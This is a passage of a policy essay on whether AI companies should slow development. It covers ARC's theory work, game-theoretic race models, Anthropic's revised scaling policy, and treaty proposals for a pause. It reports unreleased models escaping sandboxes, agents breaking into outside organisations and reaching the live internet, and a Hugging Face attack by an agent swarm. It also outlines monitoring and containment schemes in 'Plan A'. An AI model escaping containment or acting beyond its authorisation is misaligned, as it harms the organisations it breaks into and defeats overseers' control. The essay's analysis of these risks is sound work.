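Researchers and funders can choose theory today even if no one slows AI development. Christiano calls ARC's approach a backup plan. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. By his estimate, ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of losing control to AI from, say, 20% to 19.6%. That would be a remarkable achievement for a small team, but it would hardly justify a company dropping its own alignment work.

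A company that wanted to rely on theory instead would have to wait. How much waiting would help depends on whether the theory can succeed at all. ARC is betting that it isn't much harder to explain what a network does than to train the network in the first place, and Christiano thinks the odds of this are below even. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that the bet has a 40% chance of being right and that, if it is, ARC has a 25% chance of finishing in each four-year period. The chance of success after k such periods is

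0.4 × (1 − 0.75ᵏ).

This gives 10% after four years (as in Christiano's estimate), 17.5% after eight, and about 31% after twenty. The figure never exceeds 40%, so a company that waited would want several research programmes rather than one.

Christiano expects that efforts to buy time will yield months or years rather than decades, and he thinks even a four-year delay is less likely than not. He takes this as a reason to start on theory now, since people in a crisis may have little attention for new ideas. MIRI saw a similar shortage of time and concluded that it should campaign for a halt. Both responses are reasonable, but only a halt is a substitute for building the next model. A critic who answers "what would you do instead?" with "theory" gives funders something to support, but the answer tells a company what to do next only if the company can also delay.

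### AI systems that prove theorems

The wait might be shorter if AI systems could do much of the theory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

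Mathematicians hadn't checked most of this work when it appeared. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. It had warned that results without a Lean version might contain mistakes. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

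Even if most of the proofs hold up, they answer questions that OpenAI gave the model. Alignment theorists spend much of their time looking for the right question, such as what counts as an explanation of a network. Suppose proving things takes 60% of their time and AI makes that part ten times faster. Their work would then take 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even with instant proofs, it would be only 2.5 times as fast.

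The benefit is larger for programmes that have already settled on a precise question. ARC (2025) credited its unusually fast progress that year largely to the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling. Language models can already do some of ARC's technical work, and Christiano wants to hire someone to automate as much of it as possible. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, where he fears AI systems may keep producing "slop" that looks good in the short term.

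Formal proofs would also ease the worry about trusting AI systems to do alignment research, because people don't have to trust the system that wrote a proof if a separate program can check it. They still have to make sure that the theorem means what they think it means. A proof that a system meets its specification doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour that the specification leaves out.

However, relying on AI for the proofs makes theory more dependent on frontier models. OpenAI describes the model behind its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the October results came from the same model. If such models double the speed of both alignment theory and AI development, theorists are no more likely to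 finish in time. Theorists would gain most if developers used their existing models for theory and put off training stronger ones.

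## Whether others would build it anyway

Many defenders would answer with premise 1, that if a company put off training stronger models, somebody else would train them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for this in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), writing that "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He thinks the formula for powerful AI is so simple that people were probably bound to build it once they had invented the transistor. He writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." If every company in the democratic countries stopped, he expects authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a ban.

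This combines three claims:

1. Someone will build powerful AI eventually.
2. If this company stops, someone else will build it about as soon.
3. Whoever builds it instead will be less careful.

The rejoinder depends on others building powerful AI anyway, without much delay, and less carefully than the company would. If powerful AI is inevitable but stopping would put it off by thirty years, alignment researchers gain thirty years to work. If a rival would build it just as soon and just as carefully, the company can't claim to make anyone safer by carrying on. And if the rival is careless but slow, the extra time may be worth more than the company's greater care.

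Suppose the company's system would cause a catastrophe with probability 0.20 and the rival's with probability 0.30. Suppose also that each year of delay lowers the rival's figure by 0.02, because researchers learn more in the meantime (all these numbers are invented). Stopping is then the safer choice only if the rival needs at least

(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.02 = 5

extra years. If the rival's figure were 0.21, six months would be enough. So a defender has to estimate both how far behind the rivals are and how much more dangerous their systems would be.

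Even this calculation favors the defender, because it assumes that the company's system would replace the rival's. More likely, the company and its rival would each build one. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, which is higher than the 0.30 from the rival alone. To make the world safer by taking part, the company would have to reduce the rival's risk from 0.30 to below 0.125, perhaps by sharing safety methods or using its own AI to defend against the rival's.

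Anthropic gives a reason to expect some effect of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That may be true, but the effect could still be too small.

### Racing and pausing as a game

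Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. In the tables below, which also use invented numbers, the first figure in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's. In this one, racing alone pays 5:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing than by pausing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, though each would have gotten 4 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

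Now suppose racing alone pays only 3, because the winner also suffers if its system is unsafe:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A should still race if B races, but if B pauses, A does better to pause too. Once each side trusts the other to pause, neither has a reason to race. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, A expects a payoff of 4p + (1 − p) from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should pause if p is above one half.

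Which game a company thinks it is in depends partly on how hard it thinks alignment is. Suppose racing alone is worth 6 if the winner's system turns out safe and nothing if it doesn't. A company that puts the chance of safety at five in six values racing alone at 5 and sees a prisoner's dilemma. One that puts it at one half values racing alone at 3 and sees a stag hunt. The switch comes at two in three. (Greater pessimism would lower the payoff from racing together as well, which the tables ignore.)

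If company A sees a stag hunt and company B sees a prisoner's dilemma, B will race, and A, knowing this, should race too. Trust helps only if both are worried. A critic who convinces the more optimistic company that alignment is hard can therefore change what both do, without proposing a better alignment method.

The tables also cover only a single choice, whereas companies decide again with every large training run. Suppose A and B are in the prisoner's dilemma, and each pauses until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that breaks the pause gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. If each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another, breaking the pause is no better on average. But this requires each company to notice when the other breaks the pause, and it fails if winning one round gives a company such a large lead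 that later rounds don't matter. Many people in the AI industry expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, to give the winner such a lead.

### How soon others would catch up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the frontier on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Both estimates predate the models released in the summer of 2026, and both rely on benchmark scores, which can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is in practical use.

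These lags seem to support Amodei's "nearly as fast", but they measure how long it takes to follow a leader. A follower knows that the thing can be done, can often learn how from published research, and can train its model on the leader's outputs. If all the leaders stopped, a developer seven months behind might reach their level in about seven months, but it would then have to go further without anyone to copy. The lag is little help in estimating how long that would take.

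Amodei's claim is much stronger for a single company among several leaders. Suppose three companies are each equally likely to reach powerful AI at any time in the next three years, independently of one another. On average, the first gets there after nine months. If one drops out, the average rises to twelve months, a delay of three months. If two drop out, it rises to eighteen. By the earlier figures, a three-month delay lowers the risk by only 0.005, which even a slightly more careless rival would cancel out. A defender still has to show that the other leaders are more careless, which is harder when they are American companies with similar safety policies than when they are authoritarian governments.

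People have often misjudged how close their rivals were. Many of the physicists who built the American atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that the German project was nowhere near a weapon. After the war the Americans made the opposite mistake. In September 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union had already tested one in August. Soviet spies had copied American designs, so here too the leader's work helped its rival finish sooner.

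The length of a lag also depends partly on policy. Amodei wants democratic countries to deny authoritarian ones advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which he thinks could slow those countries by a few years at most, until they can build their own. Democracies could then use the lead to build AI more carefully. He calls this a path to a "slight moderation" in AI development, and says that American policymakers have largely rejected even the export controls it depends on. But if a few years' delay is possible, whether others will build powerful AI about as soon depends on decisions that governments and chipmakers are still making.

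### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures, regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, in which Anthropic said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far.

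Anthropic said that its old policy aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same, but that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It therefore separated what it would do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen".

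People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who takes significant responsibility for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and blames Anthropic for that impression. A commenter on the post quotes an earlier essay on such commitments, which described delaying development "if needed", and thinks it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

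The new policy still contains two promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic for now defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into a single year. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that *every* competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

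Neither promise applies if competitors are close and one of them is careless, which is the situation the rejoinder describes. This situation may well be common. If each of four close competitors independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, and it expects that it will often have too little information to be sure that a scenario applies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

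Version 3.0 made it harder for Anthropic to use the argument casually. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead with a model partly because other developers' systems pose unavoidable risks anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. So a critic could ask Anthropic for its evidence for premise 1, which most people who use the rejoinder never provide.

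OpenAI then paused some of its training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, cited as background the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Neither was related to its rivals' actions. Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer.

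OpenAI's second pause, in September, covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software depends on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

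Eleven days is much shorter than either of Epoch's lags, so this pause can't show what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year. It does show that a company can prevent some harm by stopping alone. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and an organisation that one of those agents has broken into is harmed even if a rival's agents might have done the same later. Premise 1 is relevant to dangers that would arrive whoever built the system, such as a superintelligence that escapes control, but it doesn't excuse the harm that a company's own systems do in the meantime.

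### Whether the claim makes itself true

Critics also argue that people who call the race inevitable help make it so. The two tables show when this is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, A races whatever it expects B to do, so predicting a race doesn't change A's choice. In the stag hunt, A pauses only if it thinks B is more likely than not to pause. If the head of a leading company convinces everyone that nobody will stop, p falls below one half and racing becomes the sensible choice, even for companies that would have preferred to pause together.

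In the same essay, Amodei rejects the idea that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He doesn't consider whether his own belief that a substantial slowdown is impossible might also be self-fulfilling, although by September he was calling on the industry to pace its progress.

A more serious charge is that safety-minded companies sped up the race. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer, while some colleagues argued for smaller steps. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, but its leaders rejected an internal proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that investors in China and Silicon Valley also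 held back from spending on this scale until they had seen ChatGPT succeed. If she is right, "someone else will build it about as soon" was probably false in 2019, and OpenAI may have brought the race forward by years.

Readers argued over Anthropic's share of the blame in the 2023 discussion of its *Core views*. One thought that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that claimed to care most about safety, were accelerating AI by racing each other. Another replied that Anthropic deserved credit for holding Claude back when it could have released it before ChatGPT and attracted a lot of investment. A third had heard that Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, and gave a roughly 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration. That estimate is a guess based on hearsay, but rivals can benefit from a model without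 having its code, because knowing that something is possible is often most of what they need.

The defender of Anthropic's restraint also ranked a company's options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something competitors hear about, demonstrating it in public, and selling it. Another person warned against praising a company merely for avoiding the worst option.

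A better argument against restraint, which some people at OpenAI made early on, is that going slowly would leave a "hardware overhang". Chips keep improving while developers wait, so when somebody starts to scale up, capabilities jump suddenly and leave less time to adapt. Christiano wrote in 2023 that this effect seemed to have been real. He guessed that it mattered more than all the extra work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. But companies that train large models buy more chips, which encourages manufacturers to make more and better ones, so some of the hardware in the overhang would not exist without the race.

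A defender can also say that it no longer matters who started the race. Several companies are now in it, with huge sums at stake, and one of them can't end it by leaving. This seems right, and it makes the claim about timing more credible for a single company in 2026 than it was in 2019. But people made much the same argument in 2019, when few others were prepared to pay for such models, which is a good reason to ask for evidence whenever a company says its rivals are just behind.

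Amodei wants "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" before anyone takes much more significant action. Mowshowitz reports in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Harlan Stewart thinks this reverses the burden of proof Anthropic accepted in 2023. Waiting for evidence is also hard to reconcile with the claim that stopping is untenable, because stronger evidence would help only if it could lead governments to act, in which case stopping is difficult rather than impossible. Mowshowitz himself objects that Amodei doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later, in case the evidence arrives.

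## A negotiated pause or slowdown as an alternative

Other critics have worked out in some detail what that capacity would involve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (November 2023) offered a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Critics had therefore published an answer to "what would you do instead?" within months of the Superalignment announcement.

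Supporters of proposals like this want to put off building the systems that need aligning until somebody knows how to align them. They don't claim that they could align AI better than the companies do. Putting off building these systems should count as an alternative under premise 3, as long as it is feasible.

### Stopping large training runs

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much fuller draft in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. A rival plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, calls this kind of halt Plan S.

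The draft limits how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a new model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², it needs neither.

The upper limit is below what it took to train some models that were somewhat behind the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted number of operations, and gpt-oss-120B about five times. People could keep using existing models.

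To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Governments would trace them through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Inside the monitored buildings, inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. They would need continuing physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves.

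Scher and his colleagues also want to ban some research, though they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 243 times as many today. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, too, and the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The ban would cover research that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the banned research, governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

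The coalition would use export controls against countries that refuse to join, then diplomacy and sanctions, and finally any other means its members have of disrupting the work. The draft's main text doesn't specify these other means, but they could presumably include sabotage or force.

The halt has no fixed end date. The draft suggests it could end when alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree on methods for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power.

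Scher and colleagues accept much of premise 1. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries agreed to pause, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that the halt has to be global. They also concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with smaller steps that build trust between the countries.

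### Slowing down on the way to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a slowdown that still ends in superintelligence. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which announced this plan in July 2026 as Plan A, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Plan A is written as a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and everyone else behaves as expected. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as basically an arms control deal that lets the United States and China take their time without each worrying that the other is racing ahead.

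Under the plan described in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the US and China stop developing new models in 2029 but keep using the old ones, and most other countries join by 2030. From 2030 to 2035, companies resume building more capable AI, up to the level of top human experts. Capabilities then stay at that level until 2039 while researchers work on alignment, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

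Plan S bans dangerous research, whereas Plan A makes research public. Companies would have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, so that governments could see what everyone was doing and agree to ban whatever alarmed them. The companies would keep their models' weights secret, because a hidden project could use them to catch up and terrorists could strip out the safeguards.

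The most important research in Plan A comes after 2035, when AIs as able as the best human scientists work on alignment. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how this is meant to be safe. The AIs stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers read the AIs' written reasoning, keep attacking their own security to find weaknesses, and train some misaligned models to study. The researchers first aim to get AIs that do alignment research honestly, and rely on the results only once they have them.

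This is close to what Leike proposed for Superalignment. The AI Futures Project is also betting on automated alignment researchers, but wants to do so without a race and with several years to check the work. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should make this bet. They argue that an early automated researcher might not be able to solve the alignment problem, and that a more capable one would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. They think such a plan might work with much more caution than the field shows today, but that relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble.

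The AI Futures Project has two main reasons for not simply stopping. The first is that treaties end. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the project as saying that even a well-implemented Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. If a deal had a 4% chance of collapsing each year (an invented figure), it would have about a 66% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty-five. The second reason is that a hidden project gets more dangerous the longer it runs.

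But Plan A has the same weakness if it collapses halfway, and by then the world would have far more data centres and much more capable AI. The plan tries to address this with "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, putting each country's chips within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal broke down, each would have to destroy its chips or risk losing them to the other. This depends on both governments destroying enormously valuable property at the moment they most want it. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 plan a*, a commenter from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the scenario, describes a variant that avoids some of this problem by restricting the supply of chips instead of building more. The commenter thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years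 in many cases.

Another commenter thinks Plan A is too weak, because researchers who share their work freely might find an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would rather let Chinese officials into American laboratories, and American officials into Chinese ones, and punish anyone who spreads the findings further. Someone replied that both governments would then have the dangerous algorithm, and each could run it in secret. Another reply attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to experiments that need a lot of computing power, which limits on chips would slow anyway. If so, small laboratories are less of a threat to Plan A, and Plan S may not need such a strict research ban.

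Supporters of these published plans now ask "what would you do instead?" themselves. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, complains that nobody has worked through the rival proposals in comparable depth, including those from OpenAI, Amodei and the White House. Alexander wants people to treat Plan A as a minimum and to ask any politician with an AI policy whether that policy would lead to an outcome as good. This use of the question is fairer than most, because governments have to choose some policy. As with other uses, though, a critic could show that Plan A was unsafe without writing a better scenario.

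### How company leaders came to support slowing down

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling on governments to "pace" AI development, meaning to slow the growth of AI's capabilities without halting it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded that they weren't certain pacing's benefits would outweigh its harms. If pacing became necessary, they wanted governments to define in advance when AI systems that do AI research become dangerous. Past that point, governments would give companies incentives to move people and chips from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They argued that all this would require preparation and listed steps to take now, including developing the technology to verify an agreement.

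In September, Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him, because a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage. He thought such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

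He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also reports his condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent that, he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

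Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a race driven by profit makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an interest in a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. This interest is a good reason for governments to set the pace, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

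Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
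3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding.
5. The law would also pace the frontier itself, by holding back models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Under the fourth principle, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the waiting period much longer. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days without a law requiring it.

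Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

### What the waiting period would achieve

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that AI will go through six more generations before people can no longer stop it, and that nothing happens during each wait. Anthropic's promise then adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared pacing to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading Part 2, he changed the 50 to 85.

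His figure is deliberately generous to Anthropic, because research doesn't stop during the wait. The company carries on with its previous model. If each new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of 14 days delays progress by

14 × (1 − 1/s) days.

With s = 1.5, each wait costs less than five days, and six of them cost four weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reached similar results with a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, which he says are very uncertain:

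| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's promise, kept throughout) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (the proposed law) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The second row is based on the generous assumption that the law takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland also estimates that postponing a training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

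In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". By Lifland's estimates, the proposed waiting period would add less than half a year, so most of the rest would have to come from a longer period or from the fifth principle. Lifland doubts that the fifth principle is the right approach for now. He would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to judge whether a safety improvement is good enough.

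The three critics disagree more about what Anthropic should do next. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what OpenAI does, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then a determined attempt to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. He supports Amodei's first three principles and calls the waiting period promising.

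Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions the proposal's underlying belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. He calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. He grants that care solves most of the problems of today's systems. But he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so the company isn't doing the world much good by racing to superintelligence to raise other companies' standards. He largely agrees with Amodei on the law itself. Both want states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause.

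### Whether governments could agree and check

Only one of Amodei's three reasons against a pause, the one about authoritarian states, concerns whether a pause is feasible. It is a strong reason against a pause that excludes China, but China's participation is central to both plans. Amodei also favours seeking a safety agreement with China, so he can't think all cooperation is hopeless.

A halt may be easier to verify than pacing. Inspectors checking for a halt mainly need to know whether chips are training a new model. Verifying pacing also requires them to judge how capable the model is and whether the safety work has kept up, which experts can't yet agree on. The inspection technology in Plan A would take one or two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten, but on-site inspectors could start checking for a halt much sooner.

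Hidden chips are a harder problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in data centres the size of small towns and the makers' sales records would help find many of the others. It thinks a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they kept improving threefold each year, as they have historically, then in just under four years 1.5% of a country's chips could do what all of them can do today (1.5% is about 1/67, and 3^3.8 is about 67). So the estimate of more than a decade presumably relies on algorithms improving much more slowly, which is one of Plan A's aims. Plan A's policy of publishing research works against that aim, since the hidden project can read the research too.

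The defender's alternative has the same problem, but worse, because without a deal each country has to worry about all of the other's chips. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* makes much the same point about secret projects, since the frontier companies are already developing AI largely in secret.

Politics was the larger obstacle in autumn 2026. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and protect American dominance. The complaint is understandable, because his essay asked for both cooperation and tighter export controls.

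The two governments were still willing to talk. In Part 2 Amodei welcomed the White House's steps that autumn to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. He also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. A hotline is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres, but Scher and colleagues would begin with roughly this kind of measure, to build confidence before anyone has to give anything up.

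The AI Futures Project thinks China has good reasons to accept a deal. China also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind, it would benefit from a deal that kept the two countries level. By the same reasoning, the American government would be harder to persuade, because the US is ahead. So would the leading companies, which the project expects to oppose Plan A strongly. Their leaders support pacing, but that doesn't refute the prediction, because none of them has accepted inspections by China or agreed to publish their research.

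Lifland's proposal to pause first could shrink the American lead. If China is about seven months behind, as Epoch estimated in January, and keeps going during the talks, a four-month American pause would leave a lead of about three months. China might then see less reason to settle for a tie. Lifland could answer that China has little reason to believe in an American slowdown while American companies are training as fast as they can. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, but a short pause with a published end date would limit the damage if he were wrong.

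The agreement also gets harder to enforce every year that governments wait for better politics. Scher and colleagues wrote that governments need to act before anyone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is much more intrusive. Given what Amodei says about AI building its successors, a halt agreed in 2027 might already need some of those controls.

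### What a delay would cost

Amodei's second reason is that AI has great benefits, which he feels personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so many people could die because of a delay.

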